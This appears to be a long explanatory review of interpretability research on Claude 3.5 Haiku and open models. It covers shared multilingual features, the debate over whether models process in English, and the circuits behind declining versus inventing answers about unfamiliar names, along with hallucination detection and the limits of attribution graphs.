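For the language, they replaced the early features that track the language at the last token with those from one of the other prompts.

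| Swap | Suppression | Insertion | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | −5× | +6× | little | minuscule | a word for "tiny" |
| "Small" to "hot" | −0.5× | +1.5× | cold | froid | a word for "cold" |
| Language | −5× | +6× | 大 (Chinese) | big (English) | grand (French) |

Each swap changed only one part of the answer. The synonym swap produced words for "small" in the prompt's language, and the language swap produced words for "large" in a different language.

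Lindsey and colleagues compared the synonym features with the antonym features. The directions that the two groups detect in the residual stream had a positive similarity for every pair, and the directions they write were at most slightly opposed. Suppressing the antonym features is therefore not the same as inserting the synonym features, and the experiment did both.

The operand swap worked at close to normal levels of activity, while the other two swaps required several times the original activation. Lindsey and colleagues call the strength of the synonym swap unnatural. But that swap started to work at about 4× in all three languages, although its features came from an English prompt. If those features had fitted the French and Chinese circuits less well, the swap would presumably have required a higher strength in those languages.

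### Why it matters that the features came from English

When a synonym feature from an English prompt was activated in the French prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the beginning of "minuscule". If the model had a separate circuit for each language, the feature might have done nothing, or it might have pushed the model towards an English word such as "little". The French and Chinese computations could evidently use the same signal as the English one.

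The swaps are good evidence that the languages share a circuit, but they don't show whether that circuit is neutral between languages or in some sense English. If the model translated "petit" into English internally, found the antonym in English and translated the result back into French, an English synonym feature swapped into the French computation would still work, because the middle of that computation would already be in English.

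### How much did the three prompts share?

The multilingual groups contained 27 features in total. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The counts differ because a feature can be active without contributing enough to the answer to survive pruning. About three quarters of the features were active in every language, but only a little over a third were influential in every language. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the influential features varied quite a bit between prompts. They had also chosen these 27 features for the multilingual groups, so 20 out of 27 is not an estimate of how much of the whole model is shared across languages.

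Lindsey and colleagues found similar overlap on three other questions, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. This time they looked only at important features active in all three languages. Depending on the prompt and language, 10% to 58% of the paths through the graph passed through these features, which made up only 0.8% to 2.6% of its nodes. A small set of shared features can therefore be involved in much of the computation, though on some prompts most paths did not pass through them. The gold question is an easier case than the others because the answer is "Au" in every language, so the model does not need to translate it.

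### Translated paragraphs

Four short questions are a small sample, so Lindsey and colleagues also ran a broader test. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer and each pair of languages, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

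Suppose that in one layer an English paragraph activates 400 features and its French translation activates 350, with 150 features in common. Together they activate 600 different features, so the overlap is 150/600, or 25%.

Some features are active on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs share some of them. To measure this baseline, the researchers made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph in the example also activated 350 features but shared only 50 with the English one, the baseline would be 50/700, or about 7%. Only overlap above the baseline suggests that the model represents the shared meaning in the same way in both languages.

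The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, middle layers work with the concepts, and late layers turn them back into tokens of a particular language. The scale of the published plot goes up to only about 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most of the features active on either version were active on just one of them.

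Claude 3.5 Haiku's features overlapped more between languages than those of the 18-layer research model. The difference was small for English and French, but considerably larger for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share a script. Anthropic reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the research model did, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

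Two models are weak evidence for a trend, though. They may have differed in training data as well as size, and each had its own transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that one concept can be split across several narrower learned features. This can happen in transcoders, so some of the gap could come from the transcoders instead of the models.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. Shared features would make this easier, but the experiments did not test it, for instance by teaching the model a new fact in French and then asking about it in Chinese.

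### Do models "think in English"?

Most language models learn from far more English text than text in any other language, and researchers disagreed before 2025 about how this affects the models' internal representations. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities: a model might work in a space centred on English, in a language-neutral space, or in the language of the prompt.

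Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at a layer before the last into token scores to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. In one task the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, they found three phases when it translated into Chinese:

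- In layers 1 to 40, no language was dominant.
- In layers 41 to 70, the lens favoured the English word, such as "flower".
- In layers 71 to 80, it favoured the Chinese word.

Wendler and colleagues found that much of the residual stream in the middle layers pointed in directions that have little effect on the output tokens, so the lens could not detect it. They propose that the model works with abstract concepts, and that these are closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates through English, though their results could suggest it.

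Schut and colleagues make the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a boat on a lake in French, the nouns for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but words such as "du" did not. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared first in English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English.

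Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors calculated from English sentences worked better than those calculated from sentences in the output language. They argue that if the space were universal, the language of the sentences used to calculate the vectors should make little difference.

The third possibility also has some support. *When Language Shapes Thought*, a 2025 paper on factual questions, found that GPT and Gemini models consistently did better in the original language than in English translation. It concludes that models are "locally monolingual", relying on the input language for internal processing as well as for writing. The accuracy results alone don't establish this, because a model that uses shared features could also do worse on a translated question if the translation lost information or replaced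 a familiar name with an unfamiliar one.

### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku used multilingual features, especially in its middle layers, but that English was its default output.

The multilingual "say large" features often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

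The English quotation-mark features had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. Their strongest negative connection was to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English. By inhibiting this feature, they indirectly promoted the English word. English thus seems to need less active promotion than the other languages, as long as nothing suppresses it.

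These connections help reconcile the earlier results. If a "large" feature were equally active on English, French and Chinese prompts but had its strongest output connection to the English word, the logit lens would show "large" in the middle layers of a French prompt, even though the feature is not specific to English. The lens measures which word the model is closest to writing, and that word's language may differ from the language, if any, in which the model represents the concept.

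The steering results are harder to explain this way, because they involve changes to the models' output. Still, English vectors might work better because the models had seen much more English, so a direction that all the languages share could be estimated more accurately from English. Schut and colleagues did find that vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, though each also had a component specific to its language.

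Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "thinking in English" means. The Claude graphs support the claim if it means that the shared concepts are more closely tied to English than to other languages, but not if it means that the model must produce an English word internally before it can answer in French. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues' paper as evidence that models often use English as their default internal representation. This leaves out half of their conclusion, because they describe the middle-layer features as multilingual and English as the default for output.

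### Different probes find different languages

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They compared the logit lens with two alternatives, using up to 12 models and up to 27 languages. One alternative was the tuned lens, which uses a learned adjustment to make each layer's activations resemble those of the last layer. The other didn't use output words. It mapped the regions of activation space that each language usually occupies, then checked which region a new activation was closest to.

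The plain logit lens consistently gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the task. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, for example, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal when the method based on regions already favoured the task's language. Neither alternative is clearly correct. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer's output, so it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it.

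The English bias also varies by model. Bayazit and colleagues studied translation between languages other than English and found a strong English alternative in Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and the weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Some of the bias therefore seems to be a real property of models trained mainly on English, and some comes from the logit lens.

### Shared features in open models

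Researchers had found shared features in open models before Anthropic published its graphs. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied activations from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word, and concluded that models represent concepts independently of language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied Llama 3 and Aya-23. For most grammatical concepts, such as past tense or masculine gender, it found several features that were influential in nearly all the languages tested. But most features mattered in only a few languages, and the number of languages per feature roughly followed a power law.

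The closest follow-up to the Claude study is by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each. To measure how multilingual a feature was, they calculated the entropy of its activity across languages:

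H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity in the first language, and so on. After rescaling, a feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, about 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, whatever the proportion of English. The researchers saw the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in their 4-layer models. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its average score rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

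This is the clearest evidence that shared features do not require English, since a model never trained on English can hardly be translating into it. Models trained on a lot of English may still be biased towards it. Harrasse and colleagues found that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training increased. Apart from Llama, the models were also very small, with at most 178 million parameters.

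Their results on output language differ somewhat from those for Claude. They found that a small group of very frequently active features in the last layers played a large part in selecting the language. Replacing one language's features with another's made the translated answer considerably more likely, but usually didn't make it the top prediction without further changes. Early features like Claude's quotation-mark features appeared on only some prompts, including one that asked for the opposite of "men". The language swap in Claude may therefore have depended on the prompt happening to end in a quotation mark.

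*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the antonym study with plain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using six adjectives in nine languages. It found hundreds of neurons that strongly tracked the language of the prompt, and tens that tracked the adjective or the kind of quality it described, such as temperature. One neuron in an early layer responded to the word for "cold" in both German ("kalter") and Spanish ("fria"). The study classified these neurons by when they were active, which is weaker evidence than the swaps in Claude.

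It did not find a neuron for "antonym" that was active across all the prompts, although it had found one for state capitals in an earlier experiment. Llama may spread the antonym operation over many neurons, which a transcoder could combine into a single feature, or it may handle more of the operation through attention.

### Does the language come before the content?

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) asked when a model's output language is determined and when its content is determined. They chose passages that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied it from a good translation of an unrelated passage.

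When the good run was a translation into English, copying its activation from layer 15 or 16 made the model switch to English. An unrelated passage worked equally well, so the copied activation supplied a language but not the passage's content at those layers. From layer 17, the matching passage worked better. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with the matching passage rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with an unrelated passage stayed near chance. The model did not settle on a specific language other than English until about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

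This fits the idea that English is the default, because these models had an English signal before the content and selected other languages after it. However, the experiments changed only the last token of the prompt, so they do not show what the models had already computed at earlier tokens.

Qian and Scherrer also looked for the early English signal with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features similarly to transcoders. Adding a single direction to the residual stream switched the model to English, but no set of sparse features reproduced the effect. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar signal, that signal might have been in the attribution graph's error nodes, and English could have played a larger role than the labelled features suggest.

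## Why does the model decline some questions and invent answers to others?

In the examples so far, Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave an answer, even when it made up the cosine of 23,423. On other questions it replies that it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues studied the difference with an invented name, Michael Batkin. They gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. They then put the question to the Assistant as a user would: "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

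### What fine-tuning changed

Developers train a model like Claude in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always ends with a sport, so naming one at random is a better prediction than admitting ignorance. In fine-tuning, developers train the model to write the replies of a character called the Assistant and discourage made-up answers.

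The same fine-tuned model gave both replies about Batkin, and the only difference was whether the text was laid out as a conversation. Fine-tuning evidently left the tendency to guess in place and added a tendency to decline that depends on the conversation format. The researchers therefore looked for a circuit that prevents guessing when the model answers as the Assistant.

### Declining by default

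Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "I", the first word of the apology. One path led from sports features to features for naming a sport, but a parallel path to "I" outweighed it. The stronger path centred on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the Assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

The "can't answer" features received input mainly from two groups of features. The first group is active in conversations between a human and the Assistant generally. The second is a group of "unknown name" features, which received input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. These features respond to last names of all kinds, not only those of unfamiliar people. The researchers named them for their role in the circuit.

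Because the Assistant features are active in any such conversation, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model declines by default and can answer only when something suppresses this default. To find out what does, they asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features related to Jordan suppressed them, both directly and through known-answer features, which are active when a user asks about people or things the model probably has information about. The known-answer features also suppressed "unknown name".

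The table below illustrates the circuit with invented numbers, for a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1.

| Input to "can't answer" (invented values) | Batkin | Jordan | A partly familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant features | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| "Unknown name" features | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known-answer features | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| **Total** | **4** | **−1** | **0.5** |
| "Can't answer" | on | off | off |

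Known-answer features suppress "can't answer" both directly and by removing the input it gets from "unknown name". A name that activates them only moderately can therefore switch "can't answer" off. Recognition in this circuit is a matter of degree, since the same features reached 28% of their level for Jordan on the Batkin prompt.

The claim that declining is the default comes from the edges in a few graphs, not from a survey of questions. Some related evidence comes from another case study, in which a user asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that produces toxic gas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the conversation format, the model wrote an immediate warning instead of its standard refusal. That refusal was about danger rather than ignorance, but it also depended on the format.

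### Changing the circuit

The researchers tested the circuit by changing one group of features at a time on both prompts. The table lists the main first tokens of the reply, where "I" starts an apology.

| Question about | Change | Strength | Probabilities for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | I 99.7%, None 0.1%, Chess 0.01% |
| Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" | −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5%, Hockey 7% |
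| Batkin | Strengthen known-answer | +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, Hockey 9%, I 9% |
| Batkin | Suppress "unknown name" | −20× | Chess 88%, Soccer 2%, Hockey 2%, I 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Strengthen "can't answer" | +20× | I 54%, Basketball 34%, None 11% |
| Jordan | Suppress known-answer | −20× | a token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" 91%, No 5% |
| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | +20× | Basketball 99%, Football 0.4% |

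The Batkin results fit the circuit well. As expected, all three changes removed the apology, and the model named a sport instead. Anthropic reports that the model claimed "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. Chess was the most likely answer in all three cases, though its probability ranged from 39% to 88%.

The Jordan results are more mixed. Strengthening "can't answer" made an apology the most likely reply. Suppressing the known-answer features removed "Basketball", but the model tended to give odd one-word replies instead of simply apologising. Some of these, such as "Underspecified", suggested uncertainty, unlike others such as "Playoffs".

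Strengthening "unknown name" did not make the model refuse. It still answered "Basketball" with 99% probability, and stronger interventions broke the model before they produced a refusal. The known-answer features stayed at about their normal level, and "can't answer" stayed low. This could mean that the known-answer features suppress "can't answer" so strongly that extra input from "unknown name" makes no difference. In that case, "unknown name" would matter for Batkin only because nothing opposes it there. But the researchers had not expected this result from the graph. Most of the interventions also had to be many times stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take both problems as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism.

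### A paper that Karpathy did not write

When replying as the Assistant, the model invented answers about Batkin only when researchers intervened. To study an error that occurred without intervention, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the famous AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write.

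The researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name a paper by him. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. Assistant features and two "unknown name" features promoted the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active.

When the researchers activated those known-answer features at +5×, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to name one. At +15×, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work about ethical decisions in business.

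On the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer features were active without any intervention, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, both groups became more active and the model declined to name a paper. The researchers suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the default refusal even though the model did not know the answer. Anthropic calls this a "misfire" of the circuit.

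Training could produce this kind of error because familiarity with a name is a good but imperfect sign that the model can answer a question about that person. The model has usually learned many facts about someone whose name appears often in the training text, but it may know what that person works on without knowing which papers they wrote. Once "can't answer" is off, the model still has to write something, and a famous paper in the right field is a plausible guess.

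### How much does the Karpathy case support?

The intervention shows that the known-answer features helped the model to answer, but not that their activation was a mistake. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt also stopped the model from giving its usual answer, which was correct. To show that the features respond to familiar names rather than to answers the model knows, researchers would need to compare many questions about well-known people, including some the model gets right and some it gets wrong.

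The model may also have had a correct answer available. In a longer version of the reply that Lindsey and colleagues print, the model corrected itself, saying that others were mainly responsible for the AlexNet paper and naming "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. If the model could recall a paper by Karpathy, the known-answer features were correctly active, and the mistake came later, when it picked a more famous paper.

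The reply after the intervention supports the same conclusion. The model wrote that Karpathy had published numerous influential papers and asked which field the user meant, whereas for Batson it had written that it had no reliable information.

In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That may happen, but it does not describe the Karpathy case, because Claude had learned at least his field. In their paper, Lindsey and colleagues more cautiously call the Batson experiments a clue to what happened with Karpathy, and claim only that at least some hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) come from misfires. *HACK* (2025) describes a separate type of hallucination, in which a model errs despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and the Karpathy answer may be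 of this type.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Four months before the Claude papers, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found features for known and unknown names in open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated the two groups. For each feature, they calculated

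separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

They did this for each of the four types and ranked features by their lowest score, so a high-ranking feature had to work for songs and cities as well as players. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

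Strongly activating the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Activating the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

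Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, yet the same features affected whether the chat model refused to answer. This suggests that the model learns to recognize familiar names during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects this recognition to declining questions. The Claude circuit fits this account, since it combines features for names with features for the Assistant.

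In their Gemma study, Ferrando and colleagues showed that changing a recognition feature changed how often a model declined. The Claude study adds that declining is a default that comes from the conversation format, and that familiar names suppress it. The Gemma study used a large set of names, where the Claude study traced a handful, and it looked at attention, which Claude's graphs hold fixed. Certain attention heads in Gemma fetch facts from the last token of a name, and activating the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. A similar feature in Claude might therefore make facts harder to retrieve as well as promoting an apology, and the graphs would not show this.

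### Do the features control refusals under normal conditions?

Both studies relied on very strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the same features matter at the levels they normally reach.

They first repeated the original result. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined from 33% to 79%. Then they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, at the name's last token only. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Setting the feature far above that range at the same token raised refusals by 12 points.

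Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If a feature fully explained the difference in refusals, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should produce all of that difference, and copying it the other way should remove all of it.

| What was swapped | Share of the difference produced | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
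| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows was statistically distinguishable from zero. The last two rows use a direction computed as the average difference between a model's activations on known and unknown names, which can include information spread over many features. This worked much better. In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information or compensated for the loss. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than adding it.

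The same doubt applies to the Claude interventions, which used strengths of up to 20×. A very large change to a feature can affect the output through parts of the model that the feature does not normally influence. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features, which may capture more of the mechanism than Ferrando and colleagues' individual features did. But only Anthropic could check this, because only it has access to the model's weights. Until it does, the experiments are better evidence that these features can control whether Claude declines than that they usually do.

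Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between recognising and declining. They asked a Gemma 2 model about invented places such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But when the researchers steered the model along the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of question, it declined less often. The direction that did produce refusals was almost perpendicular to the ones that detected invented names. That angle is weak evidence by itself, since Galeone and colleagues found that such angles do not predict which behaviours can be steered. The failed steering is stronger evidence, and it shows that a model can contain a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar without that signal being a simple switch for declining.

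### Recognition without refusal

In some models, fine-tuning seems to have created almost no connection between recognizing a name and declining to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish chat models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Before the models wrote anything, a classifier could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. It could also easily separate famous names from real but obscure ones, so it was not just detecting strange spellings.

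Yet the models hardly ever declined. They gave two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. They also often made mistakes about famous athletes. From smallest to largest, the four models gave fully correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The grading was strict and counted some cut-off answers as errors. Still, a model typically erred by identifying a well-known athlete correctly and then adding an invented achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. This resembles the Karpathy answer more than the Batkin one, because the model could be expected to recognise the name but still got details wrong.

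Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are separate and improve at different rates as models grow. The familiarity signal was already nearly perfect in the smallest model, while the number of correct answers rose sharply with model size.

Models from different developers vary widely in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects with different levels of fame. Some models often declined to answer about obscure ones, while others always produced a confident biography. Some chat models therefore either lack the default that Lindsey and colleagues found or have a weaker version of it.

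In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names as belonging to specific people. The experiment did not measure the models' internal activity, so the cause could be a recognition signal that responds to the wrong names, or a tendency to claim knowledge regardless of the signal.

### Can internal signals reveal a false answer?

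If a model has features for unfamiliar names, developers might use them to warn users about likely errors. Ferrando and colleagues tried this with a feature that is active just before a Gemma chat model starts its reply. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. Among questions the model did answer, the feature partly separated wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

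How well detection works seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B factual sentences to complete. To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the person or thing named in the sentence, they blocked the model's attention to that name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. In one of their examples, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, a wrong answer that often appears alongside his name. They classed errors that depended less on the name, such as a random city for an unknown person, as unassociated.

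| Measure for Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusal rate after training to decline | 33% | 82% |

The model produced associated errors through the same internal stages as correct answers, which explains why they were hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Associated errors were a minority overall, at 16%, but were more common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes.

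The AlexNet answer looks like an error of association, because Karpathy, deep learning and AlexNet often appear together. If so, the known-answer features would be active for the same reason as when the answer is correct, so monitoring them would not reveal the mistake. Strengthening the model's default of declining should prevent more answers like the one about Batkin, but a default strong enough to stop the Karpathy error might also block many correct answers about famous people.

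Two studies disagree about whether models give wrong answers because those answers are famous. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of the names models gave in wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, while 20% to 40% appeared more often than the correct ones alongside the name in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and found weaker evidence for an effect of fame. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. It attributes the errors to links between a person and a specific kind of fact, such as an institution or an award. The studies set different tasks, and a model may rely on fame more when it has to recall a name than when it chooses between two. AlexNet is both famous and closely linked to Karpathy's field, so either explanation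 could account for that wrong answer.

Detectors can be more accurate if they examine the answer as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which checked each item by web search. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models.

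These results are promising, but the labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also did not report separate results for associated errors, as Cheang and colleagues use the term. The AlexNet error attaches the wrong author to a real paper, which may be harder to flag than a made-up title.

### Does training reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces false statements for statistical reasons, and that later training and testing reward guessing. Their explanation does not draw on models' internal workings.

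Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Suppose half the statements to be judged are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so V/E is small. They argue that δ is also small after pretraining. If a model would misjudge 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. The model can't work out a birthday that is missing from the training text, because birthdays follow no pattern, so it can avoid these errors only by declining to answer.

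This explains "Pickleball" well. The argument about later training is about incentives. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p expects p points from guessing, so it should always guess, however small p is. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

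With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

Training incentives mostly explain the behavior at a different level from the circuit. They could determine how familiar a name has to be before a model answers, while the known-answer features could be how Claude 3.5 Haiku applied that standard. The two accounts conflict more over the Karpathy answer. If training rewarded guesses about famous people, the model had learned to name a likely paper, and "misfire" is the wrong word for its answer.

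On the Batkin prompt, the model gave an apology a probability of 99.7%, so it had not learned only to guess. Incentives to guess also do not explain why it declined for Batson but not for Karpathy, unless it could somehow estimate its chance of being right. Familiarity with the name could provide that estimate. One could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of a model with different penalties for wrong answers and checking whether, under higher penalties, a name has to be more familiar before the known-answer features switch off "can't answer".

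## How far can the graphs be trusted?

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing, even on the prompts they published.

The researchers also chose the published examples from their successes, the roughly one quarter of attempted prompts that gave them satisfying insight. A researcher can be satisfied with a graph that is wrong, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. Harder prompts would presumably have given a lower figure.

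### What the graphs leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a user asked for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

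Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. For example, when the 18-layer research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement.

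The second score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 20% of the input at every step came from error nodes, researchers could account for 80% of the output after one step back, 64% after two and 51% after three. The method therefore works worst on long chains of reasoning.

The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy. Similarly, when the model chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made the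 graph essentially useless.

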